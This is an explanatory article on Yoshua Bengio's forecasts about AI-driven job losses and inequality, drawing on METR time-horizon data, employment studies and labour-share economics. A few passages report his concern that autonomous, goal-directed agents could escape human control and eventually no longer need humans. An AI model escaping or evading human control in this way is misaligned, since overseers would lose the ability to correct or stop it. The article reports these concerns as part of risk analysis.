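# Yoshua Bengio on AI, Labour Displacement and Economic Inequality

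## Who Yoshua Bengio is and what he said about work and inequality before 2023

Yoshua Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). Deep learning uses large networks of simple computing units that learn from data. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. By then Hinton was working for Google and LeCun for Facebook, and RealClearPolicy's *AI Pioneer* (2019) counted Bengio among the few leading figures who had stayed in academia full time. He founded Mila, Montreal's AI research institute, and in 2016 co-founded a company, Element AI, while keeping his university post. For most of his career he regarded machines escaping human control as science fiction, but in 2023 he changed his mind. He signed an open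 letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement on the risk of human extinction, and told the BBC he felt "lost" about his life's work, according to *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks*. He has since launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million in funding, Fortune reports. It is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

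Bengio warned about jobs before he warned about extinction, and for different reasons. He is not an economist. He has made most of these statements in interviews, so readers have to separate his own words from headlines and journalists' summaries.

### The economic terms

Labour displacement means that machines take over tasks that people were paid to do, whether or not those people find other work. When accounting software takes over a bookkeeper's tasks, the bookkeeper has been displaced, even if they stay on with different duties or find a better job elsewhere.

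Economists divide a country's income into the labour share, which workers receive as pay, and the capital share, which owners of assets receive as profit, rent and interest. Suppose an employer replaces a bookkeeper who cost $50,000 a year with software that costs $5,000. The employer keeps the difference, unless competition forces prices down and customers get some of it. If this happens across an economy and people do not find enough new work, the labour share falls. How much inequality then grows depends on who owns the machines. Colorado State University's *Artificial Intelligence, the Future of Work, and Inequality* illustrates this with a case in which the richest 1% own the robots and most jobs disappear for everyone else. Inequality can also grow among workers, with the labour share unchanged, if pay rises for some occupations and falls for others.

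A social safety net is the set of public programmes, such as unemployment insurance and health care, that protect people who lose their income. A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no requirement to work.

### First warnings, 2016 and 2017

In January 2016, Knight (2016) asked Bengio in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* about Elon Musk's fear that researchers might "unleash the demon". Bengio thought the fear misplaced because "our machines are dumb". He worried more about misuse of AI and its social impact, "like many people losing their jobs", though he gave no figures or date. He wanted society to agree on a collective response rather than leave the outcome to "the law of the jungle".

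That autumn, in a TEDxMontreal talk titled *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence through Deep Learning*, Bengio called AI "another industrial revolution". He argued that earlier industrial revolutions had extended people's mechanical power, whereas this one would extend their mental power, so computers would replace mental labour as well as manual labour. He listed "rapid disruptive changes in the job market" among the possible harms. He also said that machines were very far from learning as broadly as people do, and that teaching computers to learn without human labels, as a two-year-old learns that a dropped ball falls, might take several more decades of basic research. This estimate was probably too cautious, since language models were learning a great deal from unlabelled text within a few years.

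Bengio made a fuller argument in an undated BetaKit interview, *Yoshua Bengio says rise of AI can lead to inequalities*, whose references to recent events place it in late 2016. He said AI would produce "immense wealth" and the question was how to spread it. Unregulated markets would increase inequality and the concentration of wealth, "and thus of power", while a large part of the population lost out because automation had taken their jobs. He wanted governments to reverse the direction of the previous three decades and redistribute the wealth. Otherwise, he said, democracy might be in serious danger, with "Trump to the power of 10, everywhere". The headline uses "can lead", but Bengio said that unregulated markets "will" have this effect. He offered no evidence for this prediction, and nearly everything he said about inequality over the next few years was a version of it.

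In January 2017 he attended a conference at Asilomar, California, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. The participants drew up 23 principles for AI, one of which is that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity". Conn (2017), in *Yoshua Bengio Interview*, asked him about this principle. "I'm a very progressive person," he answered, "so I feel very strongly that dignity and justice mean wealth is redistributed." He was "really concerned" that AI would worsen the concentration of power and wealth of the previous 30 years, and he added that a more equal society would be less likely to misuse AI.

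This is mainly a statement of values. If justice requires redistribution, it does so whether AI destroys many jobs or few. The factual part is the worry that AI will continue an existing trend, and Bengio had some economics in mind when he said it. He told Conn that he had very much enjoyed the economists' sessions, especially a talk by Jeffrey Sachs, and that data on past automation gave "a hint of what could happen in the future".

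Others could agree with the principle without sharing his reading of it. In Conn's *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (2017), Guruduth Banavar of IBM endorsed the idea but preferred to say that prosperity should be "available as an opportunity", which is compatible with very unequal results. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, thought rising inequality was a fundamental problem that was not particular to AI, but he expected AI to amplify it.

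Bengio explained in more detail how concentration works at a conference in Toronto, apparently in September 2017. AI "naturally lends itself to a winner take all", he told an Axios reporter in *Artificial intelligence pioneer calls for the breakup of Big Tech*. He said that a company with more data and customers gains an advantage that rivals find hard to overcome, and that the best laboratories attract the best scientists. When the reporter asked whether governments should break up the big technology companies, Bengio "harrumphed" and replied that they should enforce antitrust law. The headline overstates his position, since none of his quoted words goes further than that.

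Bengio tends to present this winner-take-all argument together with the one about jobs, but the two are separate. A few firms could capture most of the profits from AI without employment falling, and AI could displace many workers even if hundreds of firms competed to sell it.

### The 2018 forecast and the Industrial Revolution analogy

By 2018 interviewers were asking Bengio directly about unemployment. In Radio Canada International's *Make sure people who lose jobs due to AI get help* (2018), the reporter suggested that AI would obviously bring "big unemployment waves". Bengio said instead that he was concerned about "disruptions in the job market", and that governments should rethink the safety net and the education system. He also said that one reason he was helping to build up Canada's technology industry was that he wanted the wealth from AI to pay for helping people who lost their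 jobs. His reasoning seems to be that a country can only redistribute wealth it can tax, so a domestic AI industry would be part of the remedy.

His own company only partly fitted that plan. Vara (2018), in *Can This Startup Break Big Tech's Hold on A.I.?*, reported that Bengio and his co-founders had meant Element AI to serve startups and other small organisations that could not afford their own AI. Small customers had too little data, and the company turned to the world's 2,000 largest companies. Vara thought this was more likely to enrich powerful incumbents than to spread the benefits. Pedro Domingos, an AI professor at the University of Washington, called Bengio "a little naive", a description Bengio rejected. Vara also summarised Bengio's view that millions of people would probably lose their jobs, though new jobs would appear. In most of his other statements from the period, Bengio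 did not mention new jobs.

Bengio's most careful early statement on AI and job losses is in *Architects of Intelligence* (Packt Publishing, 2018), in which the writer Martin Ford interviews 23 AI researchers and entrepreneurs. Ford let interviewees revise and expand the edited text, so the wording is more reliable than a reporter's notes. Ford asked whether talk of a new Industrial Revolution with heavy job losses was overhyped. "No, I don't think it's overhyped," Bengio said. He was less sure "whether this is going to happen over a decade or three decades".

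He argued that even if basic research stopped the next day, engineers could build a huge number of new products from existing science. He said that hospitals used only a tiny fraction of their data, and that chips for deep learning would soon be perhaps a thousand times faster or more energy-efficient. None of these reasons depended on human-level AI, which he called far off and refused to put a date on. They support a forecast that AI will be widely used, but he did not explain how wide use would lead to large job losses. A hospital that makes better use of its records might employ fewer people, or it might treat more patients with the same staff. He also said that something like health care infrastructure takes time to change, because "society can't change infinitely fast".

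He then made a historical argument, which he credited to LeCun. Industrialisation caused great misery in the nineteenth century, but Western countries did not build their current safety nets until the 1940s and 1950s. With foresight, they could have built them much earlier, and Bengio said "hundreds of millions of people" would have led better and healthier lives. He argued that AI will probably transform work in much less than a century, so governments will have less time to respond and the harm could be larger. He concluded that governments should immediately start studying their options, including basic income pilots.

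Bengio is right that there was a long delay, but reform came in stages and reached some workers decades before the dates he gives. England had parish relief for the poor well before industrialisation. Germany introduced compulsory health, accident and old-age insurance in the 1880s, and Britain began national insurance in 1911. Broad coverage came after the Second World War.

Historians disagree more sharply about the misery. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1983 that British workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998, Charles Feinstein used revised figures to estimate that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% from the 1780s to the 1850s. Bengio's analogy fits Feinstein's numbers much better, though his "hundreds of millions" is best read as a guess. But some of the suffering came from war, fast population growth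 and disease in crowded cities, which unemployment insurance would not have prevented.

Economists who reject fears of mass unemployment usually point to the long run. The European Investment Bank essay *N'ayons pas peur de l'intelligence artificielle* dismisses predictions of massive job destruction, arguing that technology raises productivity. That is a fair objection to the claim that work will disappear for good, since the Industrial Revolution ended with more jobs and higher wages. It is a weaker objection to Bengio's point about transition, because a weaver who lost a living in 1830 got little from the higher wages of 1900.

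The Government of Canada's *Preparing for Jobs of the Future* (2018), a paper for the G7 group of rich democracies, made a similar claim about speed. It said that steam power and electricity had raised living standards, and that the difference this time was the pace of change. But speed is also the least settled part of Bengio's argument. If slow-moving institutions delay the use of AI, as he told Ford they would, they also give governments more time to prepare. The analogy is a good argument for building safety nets early, but a much weaker one for expecting any particular number of people to need them.

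### Concentration, poorer countries and the Montréal Declaration

At a Montreal conference in June 2018, according to Wavo's *Recap*, Bengio warned that countries able to invest in AI research would pull further ahead of poor ones, much as firms that already had talent, money and data would hold on to more of each. According to the same summary, he also reassured the audience that automating some tasks would free people for the more human parts of their jobs. That November, in *One of the fathers of AI is worried about its future*, Knight (2018) asked him about an AI race between nations. Bengio disliked the idea and said he would rather scientists made sure that AI served "the well-being of as many people as possible". The magazine introduced him as wanting to make the technology more accessible to the developing world.

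Some of these concerns went into the Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a set of ten non-binding principles. Bengio sat on the steering committee. The university began consultations in November 2017 and held 15 workshops with more than 500 participants, according to Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*. According to the declaration's preamble, intelligent machines can lower living standards, disrupt the job market and "exacerbate social and economic inequalities". The equity principle states that AI development must benefit everyone "by reducing social inequalities and vulnerabilities", a stronger requirement than avoiding harm. It also calls for acceptable working conditions at every stage of an AI system's life, from mining raw materials to processing data, and for recognition that people's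 online activity is labour that creates value.

The declaration is more cautious about displacement. It says that AI should collaborate with people on complex tasks, and should not replace them in duties that "require quality human relationships". That wording could cover nursing or teaching, but not accounting or warehouse work. The declaration also calls for a diverse supply of AI services to prevent monopolies. Its ten principles contain nothing on taxation, income support or retraining, and its separate policy recommendations have four themes: algorithmic governance, digital literacy, inclusion of diversity and ecological sustainability. The declaration is therefore much weaker on redistribution than what Bengio himself had been saying since 2016.

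In 2019 Bengio talked more about power than about wages. He told Bloomberg that technology left to itself "just leads to more concentration of power and wealth", a remark quoted in Futurism's *Godfather of Deep Learning*. Common Dreams reported that in an interview published by *Nature* that April, he said AI could be used "by those in power to keep that power, and to increase it", and that "self-regulation is not going to work". His examples were autonomous weapons, surveillance and discrimination, so the interview offers little evidence of his views on wages or employment.

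Bengio discussed jobs again in June 2019, this time as a political danger. When Takahashi (2019) asked him to name the biggest risk from AI in *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI*, he chose a threat to democracy and to the stability of society. He said its causes included the concentration of power in a few people, companies and countries, and "potential social unrest that could come from rapid automation". He still would not say when machines might match human intelligence, saying "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years."

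## Will AI agents replace workers? His forecast against capability tests and employment data

In 2018 Bengio could not tell Martin Ford whether large job losses would take one decade or three. By the end of 2025 he had a more definite forecast, based on the rise of AI agents, which plan and carry out many steps toward a goal with little human direction. He gave most of this forecast in December 2025 on Steven Bartlett's podcast, *The Diary of a CEO*. He added to it in a January 2026 interview with Marina Mogilko for *Silicon Valley Girl*, released in February.

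### The forecast, step by step

In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio saw a "huge commercial incentive" to build AI agents, because a chatbot can help an employee, but replacing the employee takes a system that can carry a project through alone. He repeated the argument in a July 2026 GZERO Media interview, *Yoshua Bengio*, saying that an AI needs autonomy, planning and goals of its own to take over people's jobs. He also thinks these abilities could let an AI escape human control, so his worries about jobs and about control now have a common cause.

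On the podcast, Bengio said "quadrillions of dollars" were at stake. World output is about $120 trillion a year and workers receive roughly half of it, so one quadrillion dollars is nearly 17 years of the world's pay. Earning quadrillions a year is therefore impossible at today's prices. The figure makes more sense as the present value of all future wages, but AI companies could not collect all of that, because competition would push down the price of machine labour. His argument doesn't depend on so large a figure, since capturing even 1% of the world's pay would bring in about $600 billion a year.

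Bengio expects "cognitive jobs", which he defines as work people can do behind a keyboard, to go first. He said this would happen "unless we hit a wall scientifically", and that companies, though eager, would take years to fit AI into their work. He expects physical jobs to last longer because robotics lags behind. But he called the safety of trades such as plumbing "only a temporary thing", because companies will collect more training data as they deploy more robots.

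Some jobs might survive because people want a human to do them. Bengio gave Mogilko the examples of nurses, nannies and psychotherapists, and thought managers might belong on the list too (transcript, The Singju Post, 2026). "Hopefully these will stay," he said. He was right to be tentative, since a preference for humans protects a job only if someone will pay for it. Companies automate helplines, for example, even though most callers would rather talk to a person.

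When Mogilko also asked about software engineers, Bengio said that companies might need fewer of them, but he was "not that worried", because demand for computer scientists was growing fast and they earned a lot. He worried more about people "at the bottom of the scale" in service jobs that require little expertise. He said current AI could probably replace many of them "with a bit of engineering", and companies were already trying. His larger concern was the transition to a world where machines can do most jobs and the gains go mainly to the owners of capital.

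### Where the five years came from

The title of The Diary Of A CEO's podcast episode *Creator of AI* (2025) continues "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes! These Jobs Won't Exist in 24 Months!", but Bengio gives no such deadline in his answers.

Royle (2025) covered the episode for Fortune in *The scientist that helped create AI*, under a headline that quotes Bengio as saying it is only "a matter of time" before "every single job is wiped out". That is closer to what Bengio said, since he replied "eventually, it's going to happen" when Bartlett asked whether AI would be able to do away with all work. But the headline omits his condition about scientific progress and turns a claim about what machines will be able to do into one about what employers will do. Royle also wrote that everyone's job would be affected within five years. On the podcast, Bartlett, not Bengio, brought up five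 years, while reporting something Bengio had said at an FT Live event.

That event was the Financial Times's Future of AI Summit in London on 6 November 2025. The moderator asked six AI scientists and executives how long it would take for machines to match human intelligence. Bengio saw no reason why machines could not eventually do nearly everything people do, but stressed how uncertain the timing was. He said that if one trend in planning ability continued, AI would reach "roughly the level that an employee has in their job" in about five years. He immediately added that the trend covered "only one category of engineering tasks" and that people should "not make big claims". The Singju Post's transcript attributes this answer to Yann LeCun, which must be a mistake, because LeCun had just said he did not believe current methods would reach human-level intelligence, and Bengio had made the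 same argument from the same trend earlier that year.

His claims about the trend have varied in strength. In a 2025 keynote in Montreal he said that AI would be "at human level for programming tasks" in five years, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. In the talk about commercial incentives he said "human level in five years", but noted that the data came from a particular family of tasks. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) summarised the range of outcomes he described in January 2026, from AI performing most human tasks within five years to much slower progress if the technology hits unseen limits. He told Mogilko the same month that he was "fairly agnostic about timelines". He gets the five-year figure by extending one curve, and he has never given it as a date by which jobs will disappear.

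### The curve behind the forecast

The curve comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR introduced the measure, called the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

To estimate it, METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of software and research tasks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). METR then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve relating success to the logarithm of human time, a procedure that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out in steps. The curve can be written as

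p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. A horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. It might finish in ten minutes, or fail in five.

METR also publishes a much shorter 80% horizon, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in the second half of 2025, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures the LessWrong user tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*.

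Bengio told Mogilko that AI systems could plan about "half an hour ahead", an ability he compared to a child's, and that this figure was doubling every seven months. He didn't mention a success rate, but half an hour fits the horizon at 80% success. At 50% success, the best horizon was about five hours by January 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

At one doubling every seven months, the starting figure doubles about 8.6 times in five years, which multiplies it by 380. Half an hour becomes 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks, and five hours becomes 1,900 hours, or almost a working year. Bengio called the result "human level", but METR's method has no such threshold. Five weeks is a reasonable length for an employee's project, but the comparison holds only if one accepts that the AI will fail one time in five.

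Task length has since grown faster than Bengio forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, although Cotra, who works at METR, warned that the uncertainty ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test contained too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling every 3.6 months. If the working week is also a 50% figure, the horizon grew from five hours to about 40 in ten months, an increase that would have taken 21 months at Bengio's rate.

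A faster doubling time changes the five-year result enormously:

| Starting point | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half an hour (about the 80% horizon) | 190 hours, or nearly five working weeks | 52,000 hours, or 26 working years |
| Five hours (the 50% horizon in January 2026) | 1,900 hours, or almost one working year | 520,000 hours, or 260 working years |

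Nobody can test an AI on a task that takes a person 260 years, and it is hard to say what such a number would mean. The table is a reason to distrust any five-year extrapolation of this curve, including Bengio's modest one.

Treating every doubling as the same amount of progress is also a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Bengio's half-hour horizon is at the top of the easier range, so the growth leading up to it was a poor guide to what came next, though the harder range did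 not slow the models down.

### Why a long task is not a job

METR's tasks come mainly from software and AI research, and METR says that AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. Software suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check whether a program works. Developers can then train models by letting them try millions of times and rewarding success. A salesperson or a social worker may not know for months whether a decision was right.

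The November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did badly on them. METR asked AI models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small tests of unusual work, but they are evidence that a one-week horizon does not mean a model can do any week of office work.

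Employers also need more reliability than 50% or 80%. Putting GPT-5's two figures into the formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This is only a rough illustration, because the fitted curve is not trustworthy so far from its middle, but it shows how much an employer's tolerance for mistakes matters. An AI that fails often can still save labour, but only if checking its work takes less time than doing the job.

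Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. Part of the gap may come from Naam's method, which converted scores on a general capability index into METR's units. Even so, such a large gap at companies with every reason to use AI well suggests that real work is much messier than the tests. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so AI's performance on real work would trail the benchmark by 18 months at the current pace and by three years at the pace Bengio assumed. Naam found that the gap was growing, which would make the delay longer.

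The METR curve has little bearing on the workers who concern Bengio most. Many service tasks, such as answering a billing question, take a person only a few minutes, which is well within the range of 2025 models. The cost of connecting AI to company systems, the consequences of mistakes and customers' dislike of machines protect these workers, and METR measures none of those factors.

### What has happened to employment

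Bengio also cited a 2025 employment study on the podcast. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compared workers of different ages within the same firms. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. A revised version that November put the fall at 16%. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew, and wages hardly changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

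This fits Bengio's expectation that AI will replace keyboard work first. It fits less well with his relative calm about engineers, because young software developers were among the worst affected, with employment down nearly 20% from its 2022 peak. Employment also fell among customer service workers of the same age.

It is harder to establish whether AI caused the decline. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford economists got similar results when they left out technology firms. Comparing workers within a firm removes shocks that hit all its staff equally, but not those that fall mainly on junior staff in exposed occupations, such as a hiring freeze on new programmers. The decline also began when AI models were still too weak to replace many people. A relative decline in employment can come from firms hiring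 fewer beginners without dismissing anyone.

Other studies from 2025 found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on either, and the first version of their paper ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did when computers and the internet spread. All three findings can be true, because people in their early twenties in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, and a serious loss for them would barely move a national average. The studies also rely on data from before the much stronger agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about what those agents will do.

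*AI at Work* (2026), subtitled "Mass Job Displacement Is Not Imminent", is a more recent Canadian study from IVADO, an AI research consortium led by Bengio's university. The researchers surveyed 1,015 Quebec workers that summer and analysed 94 Reddit posts. They measured what workers believe and do rather than how many have lost jobs, so the study contradicts Bengio less directly than its title suggests. They found that 43% of workers used AI at work, and 64% of those users relied on it for less than a quarter of their tasks. This means about 15% of all the workers surveyed used it for a quarter of their work or more, which supports Bengio's point that adoption takes years. Workers who expected AI to replace them completely thought it would happen in five to 30 years, which is similar to what Bengio has said.

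Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, but it is a collective work, not a statement of his own views. About 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and when he discussed it in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he separated his role as chair from his opinions as a researcher. In slides on the 2025 edition, he summarised the labour risk by saying that some workers would benefit while many others "would likely face job losses or wage declines", particularly if agents learned to complete longer sequences of tasks. The 2026 edition is more reserved, reporting no effect on overall employment so far but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. It also reports that economists disagree about whether new jobs will make up for those AI removes.

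### Whether new work will appear

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made the case for adaptation at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he compared AI to electricity, which changed the economy only after people had turned it into products and reorganised their work around them. He therefore argued that no laboratory achievement "will suddenly put us all out of work". He expects future jobs to be radically different, with people building skills that complement AI, such as judgment and taste. He also conceded that agents might take everyone's jobs, and said that his framework holds only until a sharp break with the past, such as AI systems rapidly improving themselves.

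Bengio came closest to replying six months earlier, when he told Mogilko that robots would eventually do everything people can do physically, and that any work left for people would exist because others wanted human company, "not because of ability". If he is right, economic history no longer offers its usual reassurance that displaced workers will find new kinds of work. Displaced farm workers could move to factories and offices because tractors could not do those jobs, but a sufficiently general AI could learn a new occupation as soon as it appeared. Narayanan's account of slow adoption doesn't answer this, because it concerns the speed of the change and not its eventual extent. But Bengio's only evidence that AI will become that general is the METR curve and his view that nothing in principle prevents it. Both men expect companies to take years to adopt AI, so today's modest employment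 effects can't settle the disagreement.

They also agree that AI could upset a gradual forecast by speeding up AI research. Bengio told Mogilko that AI was already speeding up this research but not yet driving it, and that progress in every other skill could accelerate if machines became as good as the best researchers. Newsroom America reported that in November 2026 METR published a heavily redacted study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Faster research would let AI do a given job sooner, but employers would still have to reorganise their work around it.

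Bengio's public warnings that autumn focused on loss of control. In September he told AFP that in the longer term AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to act in the physical world, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). He was explaining how AI could destroy humanity, which he called an extreme case. In January he had used much the same prediction about robots to explain which jobs might be left.

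## Who gains from automation: the argument from capital income to political power

Bengio doubts that displaced workers will share in what the machines produce, which makes his forecast about jobs more alarming. In January 2026 he told Mogilko that the gains from automation would probably go to the people who own the machines, and that "the vast majority of workers could be in real trouble", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He did not think governments had carefully considered how to deal with this.

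Bengio has developed the rest of the argument over a decade of interviews. Only a few companies and countries can afford to build the most advanced AI, so wealth concentrates. The wealthy buy political influence and use it to protect their wealth. Eventually a few people hold power that nobody can check, which he considers the opposite of democracy.

### From wages to capital income

Economists often analyse automation with a model that Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In the model, production is a list of tasks that firms assign either to people or to machines. Giving a task to a machine has two opposite effects on wages. Workers have fewer tasks to compete for, which pushes pay down. But production becomes cheaper, so firms produce more and need more of the work that people still do, which pushes pay up. Firms can also invent new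 tasks for people, which raises pay too. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave the example of spreadsheets, which took over the simpler parts of accounting and made accountants more productive.

Automation's net effect on workers depends partly on how much money it saves. When $5,000 software replaces a $50,000 bookkeeper, the employer or its customers can spend some of the $45,000 saved on other people's work. Software that costs $49,000 displaces the same bookkeeper but creates almost no new demand, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call "so-so" automation. Excellent AI can therefore be better for workers than mediocre AI, as long as there is other work for them to do.

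The effects come together in one equation:

average pay = labour share × output per worker

Automation lowers the labour share and raises output per worker. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60% of it. AI raises output to 150 but cuts the labour share to 30%, and the number of workers stays the same. Total pay falls from 60 to 45, while capital income rises from 40 to 105. The result changes if workers keep a larger share:

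| Output | Labour share | Total pay | Capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (before AI) | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 150 | 30% | 45 | 105 |
| 150 | 40% | 60 | 90 |
| 150 | 50% | 75 | 75 |

Workers' total pay rises if they keep more than 40% of the larger output. At 50%, it rises by a quarter, but capital income nearly doubles, so inequality between workers and owners still grows. Faster growth can also help workers. If the labour share stays at 30%, total pay recovers once output reaches 200. Bengio says that the gains will go to capital and that workers will be in trouble, but these are separate claims, because most of the gains could go to capital while pay rises.

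Workers can own capital too, but most own very little. Barr reports that the bottom half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth and the top tenth hold 59%. If the extra 65 of capital income in the first case were divided in the same proportions, the bottom half would get less than 2 and the top tenth about 38.

Past changes in the labour share were much smaller than the 30-point fall in this example. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated in 2014 that the labour share of companies' income worldwide had fallen by about five percentage points since 1975. A fall as large as the one in the example would require a technology that replaces people far more widely than computers did.

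Bengio expects that kind of technology, and some economists have modelled it. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh studied AI that can eventually do every task people can do. They found that wages can keep rising if there are always enough tasks too complex for current machines. If human work has a maximum complexity and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before then if automation displaces workers faster than investment creates work for them.

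In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2025) describe two stages. In the first stage, the labour share falls and inequality rises, and in the second, AI systems produce and absorb most of the value. They note that governments now raise most of their revenue from labour income, so this revenue may shrink just as displaced workers need help.

A tiny labour share doesn't have to mean poverty. If it fell to 1% in the illustration, workers would earn as much as before once output had grown 60-fold. That would take about 22 years at 20% growth a year, a pace no large economy has sustained for so long. In 2026 slides for the Bank of England, Korinek sketched a good outcome in which machine-made goods keep getting cheaper, people become much more prosperous, and the "human touch" remains scarce. Bengio similarly hopes that people will still want human nurses and nannies.

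Acemoglu has been the best-known sceptic about the size of these effects. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, because firms would find it profitable to automate less than 5% of tasks in that time. He made the estimate before AI agents could do much, and it now looks too low. But like Bengio, he expected AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income.

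By July 2026, Acemoglu and Bengio had both signed a public statement calling for urgent preparation for AI's economic effects. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Acemoglu was among more than 200 economists and AI researchers who signed. An Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal reported that Bengio also signed. The statement mentions both large-scale job displacement and major gains in living standards. One of its organisers, the Toronto economist Ajay Agrawal, said that whether AI raises living standards broadly or concentrates wealth "is not predetermined". That is more open than Bengio's "probably", and the task model supports Agrawal's view because its result varies with the combination of growth and labour share.

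### Who owns the machines

Bengio's argument that few will own AI starts with the cost of building it. "Very few organizations and very few countries will be able to do it," he said of building AI systems that cost billions of dollars, in Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who's going to control that power?* Investment has since grown, with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planning up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

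Barr gives two reasons why the leading AI companies might stay ahead. Larger companies can spread the cost of data, computing power and research over more customers, an advantage that Korinek and Jai Vipra analysed in a 2025 paper on competition in AI. Leading companies can also use their own AI to develop the next model, which gives them an advantage over rivals with weaker AI. Barr presents this as one scenario. In another, AI becomes a commodity that small firms can afford.

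There is also good evidence for the scenario in which AI is cheap. American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights, which anyone with enough computing power can run. The Record covered a congressional report on this in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). A developer cannot charge much for a model when customers can get one nearly as good for little more than the cost of running it. Heavy spending doesn't guarantee profits either. Many investors in Britain's railway boom of the 1840s lost money, though passengers could still use the railways they had funded.

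Cheap AI weakens Bengio's claim about who will get rich, but not his claim about wages. A company that automates its helpline with a free Chinese model saves more than one that pays OpenAI, but the workers it replaces are no better off. The gains move from AI developers to the owners of other companies, who are more numerous but still mostly wealthy. Customers benefit if those companies compete on price. The economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton argue that such benefits are far from inevitable, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025).

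### From wealth to political influence

Bengio told Axios in 2017 that "concentration of wealth leads to concentration of power." On Steven Bartlett's podcast in December 2025, he called concentrated wealth a first step towards concentrated power. He also said the process reinforces itself, because richer people can influence politics more and so become richer still.

Even if wealth buys political power that brings more wealth, the gains may shrink with each round. Suppose an extra $1 billion buys political favours worth $100 million, those buy favours worth $10 million, and so on. The total comes to about $1.11 billion, only 11% more than the original sum. It grows without limit only if each extra dollar buys favours worth at least a dollar. Bengio has not said how strong he thinks the effect is, and it is very hard to measure.

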